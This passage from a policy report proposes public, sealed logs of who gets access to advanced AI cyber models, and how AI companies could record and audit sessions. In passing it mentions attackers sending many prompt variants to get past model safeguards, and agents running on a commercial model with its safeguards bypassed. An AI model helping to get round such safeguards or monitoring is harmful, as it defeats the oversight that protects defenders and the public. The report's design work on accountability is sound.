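| **Impersonation** | The real organisation, by reading the log | The real organisation, by asking about its own name | Nobody |
| **Lapsed vetting** | Anyone, from the dates | Auditors at once; the public after opening | Nobody, unless the company counts old checks |
| **Favouritism** | Rivals and journalists | Auditors at once; rivals after opening | Anyone, but only for whole sectors |
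| **Missing grant** | Anyone who hears of the access elsewhere | Auditors who can see the accounts | Auditors who can see the accounts |

### Would it tell attackers whom to rob?

Publishing the names of organisations with access could help attackers choose targets. A criminal who stole Northmoor's account could write exploits with a model that the AI company would not knowingly give to criminals, and a small utility is probably easier to break into than the AI company. Attackers could also use the list to guess which organisations had reports of flaws they had not yet fixed. Philippe and colleagues designed their sealed declarations because North Korea feared that an open declaration would serve as a "target list" for a preventive attack.

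Many of the targets are already public, including the banks that OpenAI has named and Cisco, which Constantin identified as a Mythos user. An attacker looking for AI accounts to steal would think of these companies anyway. But other users remain anonymous, and naming one, such as a water company, could still expose it to attackers. *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, in the Free Press Journal, reports that Anthropic gave access to a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that the person who told reporters how many US organisations would get Mythos 5 declined to be named because the matter was so sensitive.

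Another reply is that accounts should be safe even if everyone knows who has them. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) accepts that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but argues that secrecy should not be the main protection. If only secrecy keeps a thief out of Northmoor's account, the AI company needs better controls, such as the physical keys and approved network addresses that OpenAI already requires for some users.

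This is a good argument for stronger controls, but a weaker one for publishing names. Security experts favour openness about a system's design largely because it lets outsiders find flaws and help fix them. Publishing the names of people who have access does not improve the controls in this way.

Hall and colleagues also write that researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the developer privately, and publish once there has been time for a fix. An AI company could similarly delay publishing an entry for six months, by which time freely available models might have caught up with the one in the entry. The delay would protect Northmoor less than it seems to, because a utility that had last year's model probably has this year's too. Six months would also be far too long for a victim of impersonation to wait, so organisations would need to be able to ask about entries under their own names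 from the first day.

The log should therefore have different rules for different grantees. Large technology companies, banks and government departments that can defend themselves could be named from the start, with the purpose of their access described only in general terms. Entries for small utilities and hospitals could stay sealed until their access ends. The thousands of individuals in OpenAI's programme should appear only in the totals, since a permanent public record of their names would expose them for little benefit. AI companies would be tempted to call every customer sensitive, much as opponents of redaction in CT expected cautious companies to hide every domain name. The rules would therefore have to define who qualifies for a sealed entry, and each AI company would have to publish how many it had used.

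## Could the use of AI cyber capabilities be logged without exposing defenders' secrets?

A log of access grants would show that Northmoor Water is allowed to use a cyber model, but not what it does with the model. Similarly, CT logs record that a certificate exists but not how anyone uses it, so they would not have contained the browser queries that revealed the scale of the DigiNotar attack.

AI companies are better placed to see how their models are used. The models run on the companies' own computers or a cloud partner's, so every request to write an exploit passes through a system that can record it. But a record detailed enough to reveal an attack may also contain a defender's most sensitive secrets.

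### What the companies keep

By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and answers, along with the results of its automated checks, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect someone from harm.

Anthropic has a stricter rule for its strongest models and normally keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, including Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. The company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Someone trying to get past the safeguards may send hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, and a spying campaign may consist of many sessions that each look harmless.

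Anthropic mostly uses automated systems to read conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in some cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a tamper-proof log. Anthropic already uses this log to monitor its reviewers, but the public cannot inspect it.

Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for approved security teams. The approval e-mail, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits each team to the uses it described in its application. Anthropic monitors the team's behaviour, which it can compare with those written uses, and may narrow or revoke the team's access.

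Thirty days may be too short for an investigation. The DigiNotar fraud was discovered 72 days after the intruder first got in. An AI company that deleted each record after 30 days would by then have none from the first six weeks.

### Evidence in the customer's hands

Many companies want zero data retention, which conflicts with monitoring across requests. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its programme, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic now requires everyone in the programme to accept data retention, except organisations that have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, a help page for a coding tool that offers Claude models, warns customers that Cursor cannot honour their retention policy for requests to the cyber-verified versions of those models.

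Both companies have since looked for a compromise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related requests together while the content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI to appeal or help an investigation.

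Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement. Customers can keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated flags go directly to the customers' staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that OpenAI's system detects misuse but is not a forensic record. In his view, zero data retention shifts the burden of producing evidence to the customer.

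That works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose employee's login has been stolen has good reason to read the flags and preserve the records. But when the customer is the suspect, the suspect holds the only full record and could alter or delete it.

### Sealing what nobody can publish

Publishing the records would solve that problem but create worse ones. A record of security work may contain an unfixed flaw, a working exploit for it, a client's source code and a map of the client's network. If OpenAI had published the sessions in which GPT-6 Cyber attacked Linux, it would have given attackers hundreds of unfixed flaws. Anthropic's customers also mentioned privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may read.

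The AI company could log each session as a commitment, the kind of sealed entry described for access grants, which would lock in the session's contents without revealing them. Even under zero data retention, the company has the prompts and answers while it processes them. It could hash each session together with a random number, keep the hash, and leave the contents and the random number with the customer. It could then put the day's hashes into a Merkle tree and publish only the root.

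With a million sessions a day, proving that a particular session was in the tree would take 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the customer later changed one word of the session, its hash would no longer match. If the customer deleted the session, the AI company's list would still show that a session had taken place and when.

A hash cannot restore a deleted record, so the customer would have to keep the contents for much longer than 30 days. A year seems reasonable for the most permissive models.

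Some records could become public later, as reports of software flaws usually do. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so secrecy does not stop an attacker from finding it independently. The record of a session about a software flaw could therefore become public some time after the software's developer releases a fix, or by a set deadline if no fix appears. The exploit and the client's name should have separate seals, so the customer can open one without the other.

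Other records, such as the layout of a water company's network, should probably never become public. An auditor with confidential access could still open a sample of sessions and compare them with the purpose the customer declared. If 50 sessions were abusive, an auditor who opened one session in 100 at random would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The chance would be higher if the auditor also opened the sessions that automated checks had flagged.

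### A design for secret court orders

The closest detailed design is the public log of secret US surveillance orders that Frankle and colleagues proposed in 2018. Secrecy around these orders can hide abuse. In 2016, for example, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

The design trusts judges to follow the procedure but assumes that agencies and companies may cheat. It works in four steps:

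1. The judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request to the company. It adds a zero-knowledge argument, which proves a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the request names the same account as the judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied and an argument that it kept to the order.
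4. The courts regularly publish joint totals.

A forged order would fail at the second step because no judge would have posted a matching commitment. If linking the request to one order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

Frankle and colleagues measured what this would cost:

| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Size of one argument | 287 bytes |
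| Creating an argument | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a match with one known order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Storing the keys for creating all the kinds of argument | About 1 gigabyte |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

The last figure is optimistic because all the simulated courts ran on a single computer and timing began only after the appeal courts had received the judges' figures. Setting up the proof system also requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several respected institutions generate the numbers together, which is safe if at least one is honest and destroys its share.

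The same structure could show that a security firm had permission to attack a system. Suppose Northmoor hires Calder Security, an invented firm, to test its treatment plants. Northmoor would take the judge's role and seal a list of the systems Calder may attack. Calder would seal the target of each request to the model and prove that the target was on Northmoor's list. OpenAI's users now only promise to stay within their authorisation. These proofs would give outsiders some evidence that they had done so.

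It would not cover everything, since a request to write an exploit for a common program may name no target. Somebody would also have to check that Northmoor controlled the systems on its list, perhaps with the kind of test that CAs use for domains. The 2018 experiments used messages of at most 1,232 bytes, and the keys and the time needed to create a proof grew with the length of the message. A one-megabyte session is about 800 times as long. Newer software would help, but proofs about a short field such as a target are much more practical than proofs about a whole session.

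MIT News reported in 2018 that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges. No court seems to have adopted the design since, although researchers have combined similar tools for other purposes. *STAR* (2019) describes a system that keeps research data encrypted and records every statistical test on a public ledger, so that researchers cannot hide failed tests.

Proofs about totals could also help the public judge AI companies. A company could prove that its published number of flagged sessions matched its sealed records. Several companies could jointly calculate how many customers had more than ten flagged sessions, as the 2018 design does for courts that issue more than ten orders for Google's data. However, a company could calculate a total correctly from incomplete data. *CoSMeTIC* (2026), a proposal for clinical research, criticises earlier systems for treating a dataset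 as a single block and aims to account for each record. With such proofs, a customer who knew about a flagged session could check that the company had counted it.

### A security firm under suspicion

Suppose that on 20 May 2027, while Calder is working for Northmoor, someone breaks into an unrelated company, Eastmarsh Freight. Eastmarsh recovers the attacker's program and finds traces that lead to Calder's network. Calder denies involvement.

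The AI company has sealed all of Calder's sessions and numbered them in order. A court-appointed expert asks Calder to open the 212 sessions from 1 to 20 May. Calder opens 209 and says it has lost the other three. The expert knows all three took place on the night before the break-in. This does not prove that Calder attacked Eastmarsh, but without the seals Calder could have handed over 209 sessions and claimed there were no others.

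What the expert could conclude depends on what the sessions contained:

| Finding | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| All 212 sessions match their seals | Calder has not altered or withheld any logged session | Whether the log contains every session |
| One session contains the attacker's program | The model wrote the program through Calder's account before the break-in | Whether Calder used it, a thief had Calder's login, or someone copied the program later |
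| Every named target is on Northmoor's list | The logged sessions named only systems that Northmoor had approved | Whether Calder used an exploit from those sessions elsewhere |
| No session contains the program | The model did not produce it in a logged session | Whether Calder used another account or another model |

The log is therefore more useful for supporting an accusation than for clearing an innocent firm. Calder could show that it had hidden none of its logged sessions but could not prove that it had never used an open-weight model on its own machines.

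Calder and the AI company could at least protect themselves against each other. If Calder signed every request, the AI company could not invent one to frame it. If the AI company returned a signed receipt for every session, Calder could prove that a session was missing from the log. But a firm would not report a missing session that incriminated it, and an AI company that had agreed to help the firm would not log that session.

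Frankle and colleagues write that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches what happened. They rely on courts to catch collusion, but an attack on Eastmarsh would reach a court only if someone had already detected it.

### Can hardware show that nothing is missing?

Trusted hardware could make it harder to leave sessions out of the log. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement identifying that program, which is called remote attestation. An AI company could run its logging program in such an area and make the model accept requests only from that program. Outsiders could then check that the program seals every session it handles, without seeing the contents.

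AI companies are already considering such hardware for monitoring. Tetali, an engineer who leads a privacy team at OpenAI, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that attestation and related methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy because others can audit them. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates matter for logging because each new version of the program needs its own inspection, and an AI company may change its software often.

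Attestation shows what one program on one machine did, but not whether the company has another copy of the model on a machine without the logging program. An auditor would have to look for such copies by comparing the log with independent records, such as customers' bills, the cloud provider's records and the list of machines that hold the model. To hide a session, the company would then have to falsify several records, including some it doesn't control. Omissions would be riskier for the company, but still possible.

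### Would monitoring drive defenders to open models?

Defenders who dislike these rules can run an open-weight model where no AI company can monitor its use. If many did so, monitoring would mainly cover people with the least to hide, and the defenders who switched would give up the strongest models.

Anthropic's experience suggests that some customers do object. Its 30-day data retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, and many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use the new models. In August, OpenAI promoted its own system as an alternative. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes this as a competitive wedge between the two companies. By September, Anthropic was offering eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models until the new safeguards were ready.

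But these customers mostly objected to who would hold and read their data. More than 100 of them, including large banks, helped Anthropic design a system that still monitors them. Hugging Face is the best-known defender to turn to an open model, and it did so because the commercial models refused its requests. Approved users get fewer refusals, which gives them a reason to accept some monitoring.

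The objection is therefore strong against a rule that AI companies must hold every defender's records, but much weaker against sealing records that stay with the customer, because sealing would not let anyone read more than they can today. Opening records to auditors would let the auditors read more, and some firms might leave over it, such as those whose contracts forbid showing a client's data to anyone else. The rules could let these firms choose an auditor their clients accept.

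Defenders may accept sealed logs and audits for a model that finds flaws no open model can find, but they will have little reason to accept them once they can download an equally capable open model. Companies should therefore apply the strictest logging only to their most capable cyber models and relax it as open models catch up.

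## Who could require such logging, and what would enforce it?

Certificate authorities (CAs) log their certificates because browsers make unlogged ones nearly useless. Browsers can do this because they are separate from the CAs, handle each certificate when it is used, and can refuse an unlogged one without waiting for an investigation.

If an AI company runs its own log, no outside party enforces it, because the company both approves users and runs the system that gives them access. OpenAI also writes the rules for its approved users, and those in *Trusted Access for Cyber* include bans on stealing data and on unauthorised testing.

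Such a log constrains the company only as far as other people can discover omissions and penalise them. Suppose a hidden grant of access to a favoured customer is worth $10 million to the company and has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million for the company to expect a loss from hiding the grant. If the chance of discovery were 95 per cent, a penalty of about $10.5 million would be enough.

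Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to refuse something. The candidates differ in what they could refuse and when they would check:

| Who | What it could refuse | When it would check | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Browser (for certificates)** | A connection | At every connection | Software that ignores SCTs |
| **Government, through export controls** | A licence to give foreigners access | Before access starts | Grants that involve no foreigners |
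| **Government, as a buyer** | A contract | At signing or renewal | Companies that can do without the contract |
| **Cloud platform** | A request to the model | At every request | Requests that take another route |
| **Joint body of AI companies** | Recognition of a member's grants | When a customer applies to a second member | Customers who need only one company |
| **Insurer** | Cover, or payment of a claim | At renewal or after a loss | Organisations without cyber insurance |
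| **Client of a security firm** | The job | Before the work starts | Organisations that test only their own systems |

### Governments

The US Commerce Department had a power close to a browser's in June 2026, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which said Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations listed in "Annex A" and their foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

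Annex A was in effect a register of access grants with the force of law, but the public could not read it. Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies would get access. Even a published copy would not have shown later changes, whereas an append-only log would record every addition and removal.

Albergotti and Smith report that US officials were concerned about a Mythos partner's links to China. The partner was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. If Anthropic had publicly logged its grants of access, other people who knew the partner might have raised that concern earlier, or answered it.

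Export controls work quickly. Anthropic disabled both models within hours of the order, then negotiated with the department in private for 18 days, until the controls ended on 30 June. Five US senators recounted the episode in a letter to the administration (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

But export controls apply to foreigners, including those working in the United States. The June order cut off Americans too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. A cyber programme that verifies each user could distinguish Americans from foreigners. A utility with only American staff would then need no licence, so a logging rule attached to licences would not cover it.

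A government could require an AI company to log all its grants of cyber access as a condition of a contract. Companies that want federal work already have reason to cooperate, and TechTarget, a technology news publisher, questions whether the government's voluntary review of new models is really voluntary for them. The government could also require logging as a condition of its help for defenders. The June executive order told the government's civilian cyber defence agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced models where appropriate.

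A contract does little to help the government detect a hidden grant unless it includes a right to inspect the company's accounts. The government might also want to keep some grants secret, such as the National Security Agency's access to Mythos. It could seal those entries, but it should not be able to leave them out of the log.

### Cloud platforms

A cloud platform could copy the browser's check most closely. Suppose the AI company logs Northmoor's grant, then puts proof of the log entry into the digital credential that Northmoor's software sends with every request. The cloud company's gateway would check the proof, the expiry date and any revocation before passing the request to the model, and would reject the request if the grant was not in the log.

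This works only if every request has to go through the gateway. OpenAI offers its cyber programme through Amazon's cloud but also serves customers directly. A cloud company that only rents out machines may not see who is using the model on them. The AI company would therefore have to put the gateway in front of every copy of its cyber models.

Intermediaries leave another gap. Accenture, a consultancy in OpenAI's partner programme, plans to combine the cyber models with its managed security services. The gateway would identify Accenture's grant but not the client that benefits from it, unless partners had to log their clients too.

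Cloud companies would be reluctant to refuse requests that earn them money. A company that did so alone would also lose customers to its rivals, whereas CAs could not avoid Chrome. Still, according to Axios, Lutnick imposed the June controls after Amazon, itself a cloud company, had raised concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken these concerns seriously.

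### Other AI companies, clients and insurers

AI companies could also enforce logging on one another. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted each other's identity checks, so that an organisation approved by one could join another's programme more quickly. They could agree to accept only checks recorded in a public log. Each company would then rely on the others' entries and have a reason to complain about careless ones.

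A shared standard might also help the companies resist political pressure. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that without one, each company risks negotiating its terms with governments alone. However, a joint body would rely on competitors to punish one another, and they might prefer to overlook each other's lapses.

Clients of security firms have a more direct interest in the log. Northmoor could look up Calder Security's grant before letting the firm attack its treatment plants, and refuse to hire it if the grant is missing or has expired. Calder would then press the AI company to log Calder's access, much as a website owner presses a CA for a certificate that works in Chrome.

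An insurer could charge more for unlogged access or refuse to pay for damage involving it. After a large loss, it would have a strong financial reason to search the records. But the insurer would usually act long after the access began, and an insured organisation might accept a higher premium to stay out of the log.

The most workable arrangement is probably for governments to require a gateway in their contracts with AI companies and for cloud companies to run it. If the same requirement applied to every cloud, none would lose business by enforcing it. Clients could add pressure by checking the log before hiring a security firm.

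### What the 2026 texts ask for

No law, order or company plan from 2026 seems to require a public record of access grants. The most important American text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It calls for a voluntary framework under which AI companies can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access to powerful models, but it does not require anyone to record or publish the choices.

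The order also rules out reading its section on new models as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A duty to publish grants of access need not be a licensing requirement, since a company could still choose its own customers. But the order does not create that duty, so a general rule would probably need a law from Congress. Just Security, a website on law and national security, points out that the order never defines "trusted partner" or specifies how long early access lasts. Without written criteria, it would be hard to use a log to check whether a partner qualified.

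Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. It was supposed to cover which trusted partners would get early access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. The order classifies the tests of models' cyber abilities but not the framework.

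People who objected to this secrecy asked mainly for the rules:

- **The senators.** In August, they asked for the standards behind restrictions on models, the officials responsible and a way for companies to appeal. They also asked how the administration "memorializes" changes that it tells companies to make to their models, in line with federal laws on records and freedom of information. That request concerns records of government demands, not of who has access.
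- **Advocacy groups.** In September, 28 groups from across the political spectrum signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They asked for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", and accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts.
- **Center for American Progress.** In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning think tank called for "mandated disclosure" and court review whenever a government restricts a model. It described two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

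OpenAI's proposals focus on spreading access and improving security. The closest request to public logging in OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, is that AI companies "ensure agentic identities are traceable and accountable". This would help connect an AI agent's actions with whoever is responsible for it, but would not reveal who approved that person or why. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, urges governments to require AI developers, the services that run their models, and users to secure the systems they control. A similar law could also require the services that run cyber models to check a log.

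GAO, Congress's audit agency, offers 16 policy options in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), and none of their titles mentions records of access. One option is a risk-based approach to buying AI products, under which an agency could decide to buy cyber models only from companies that log the access they grant.

### After a bad entry

An entry that looks wrong may have an innocent explanation, as Google's mistaken alarm over its own Brazilian certificate showed. The response should therefore depend on the evidence and the danger:

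| Response | Reason | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | A doubtful entry, such as a renewal based on an old identity check | Anyone may ask; the AI company must answer publicly by a deadline |
| **Suspension** | Signs of a stolen account, an impostor or an attack | The AI company, immediately |
| **Revocation** | The organisation broke the rules or never met the criteria | The AI company, after hearing the organisation, with an appeal to an outside panel |
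| **Loss of the right to grant** | The AI company hid grants or repeatedly ignored its own criteria | Whoever imposed the logging rule, with an appeal to a court |

Suspension has to be quick, so the hearing should come afterwards. In their letter, the senators asked about protections for AI companies facing government restrictions: notice, a chance to present technical evidence, protection of business secrets, deadlines, rules for emergencies, and reconsideration or appeal. A water company that loses its access needs much the same protections, because it may lose a tool it relies on for defence.

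Taking away a company's right to grant access is the hardest penalty to use. Browser makers took many months to stop trusting Symantec because so many websites depended on it, and far fewer companies make the strongest cyber models than issue certificates. Cutting one off immediately would hurt all its customers. The enforcer could instead block new grants and let existing ones run until they expired, as browsers do with SCTs from a retired log. If grants lasted six months, as Northmoor's does, the last would expire within six months of the block, and defenders would have time to move to another company.

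The enforcer should not also choose who gets access. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and secretly denies it to the Democratic National Committee. That government would have no reason to punish an AI company for carrying out its choice. So an outside panel or a court should make the final decision on disputed grants of access, even if a government contract creates the duty to log them.

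### Logging, inspection and totals

Confidential inspection would expose less about defenders than a public log would. An inspector can also check application files and working accounts, which readers of a log cannot do. Such inspection already happens to some extent. When OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group, it told the US government which partners were taking part.

However, the public has to trust the inspector, which is easier if the inspector's powers are public. RUSI's analysis contrasts the EU's AI Act with the American order, whose threshold is classified. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let the EU AI Office request information from AI companies and evaluate their models, with help from independent experts. Similar powers could be used to inspect grants, although these were written for checking models.

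Periodic totals, such as OpenAI's rounded figures from April, expose even less. Exact quarterly figures would show whether approvals had suddenly risen or revocations had stopped, but nobody could use them to suspend an account because they do not identify individual accounts.

Inspections and totals also come after access has begun. A log entry can be a condition of access, because a gateway can check it automatically at every request. This works even if the entry is sealed. The AI company would reveal the contents of Northmoor's entry only to the gateway, which would check that they matched the commitment in the log. The public would see only the sealed version.

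The three methods work best together. The log would make unrecorded grants hard to use, and totals would show the public how many entries remained sealed. Inspectors would look for routes around the gateway and judge whether organisations deserved their access. If a government would accept only one method, inspection with published legal powers would probably achieve more than a log without a gateway, because an inspector could at least find missing grants.

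### Models that need no grant

None of this applies to open-weight models, which need no approval. The White House framework explicitly exempts them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Logging is therefore worthwhile only during the short time that closed models keep their lead. The research group Epoch AI compares models' hacking abilities on an index that combines results from several tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open-weight model would match it in about May or June 2027.

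The gap may be smaller for other abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in general ability on 3 December. If the cyber gap also shrank to three months, a six-month grant would last twice as long as the advantage that justified logging it. But an average score can hide differences between tasks. RUSI's analysis notes that closed models still had an advantage in the hardest reasoning about exploits.

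Open models can already do serious damage. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. No log of access grants would record this work.

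An investigator may not know whether a log is relevant. Ondrejka notes that Hugging Face's staff could not tell at first whether the agents attacking them ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open one. They found out only because OpenAI identified the models as its own. In most attacks nobody would volunteer this information, so finding no matching grant would not rule out the AI companies' customers as the attackers.

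The senators warned that unpredictable American restrictions also encourage companies to choose Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to run. A log with clear criteria might make access more predictable, but slow approvals or publishing sensitive names could still drive defenders away.

The six-to-seven-month gap is still long enough for defenders to fix many flaws, and each stronger closed model opens a new gap. But legislators cannot write a new rule for every model in that time. Even Google needed 21 months to introduce its logging requirement, about three times as long as the gap. A logging rule should therefore cover any closed model whose cyber abilities clearly exceed those of the best open model, with independent testers reviewing the comparison every few months. An AI company could then stop logging new grants of access to GPT-6 Cyber when an open model caught up, but would have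 to log grants for a stronger successor from the first day.
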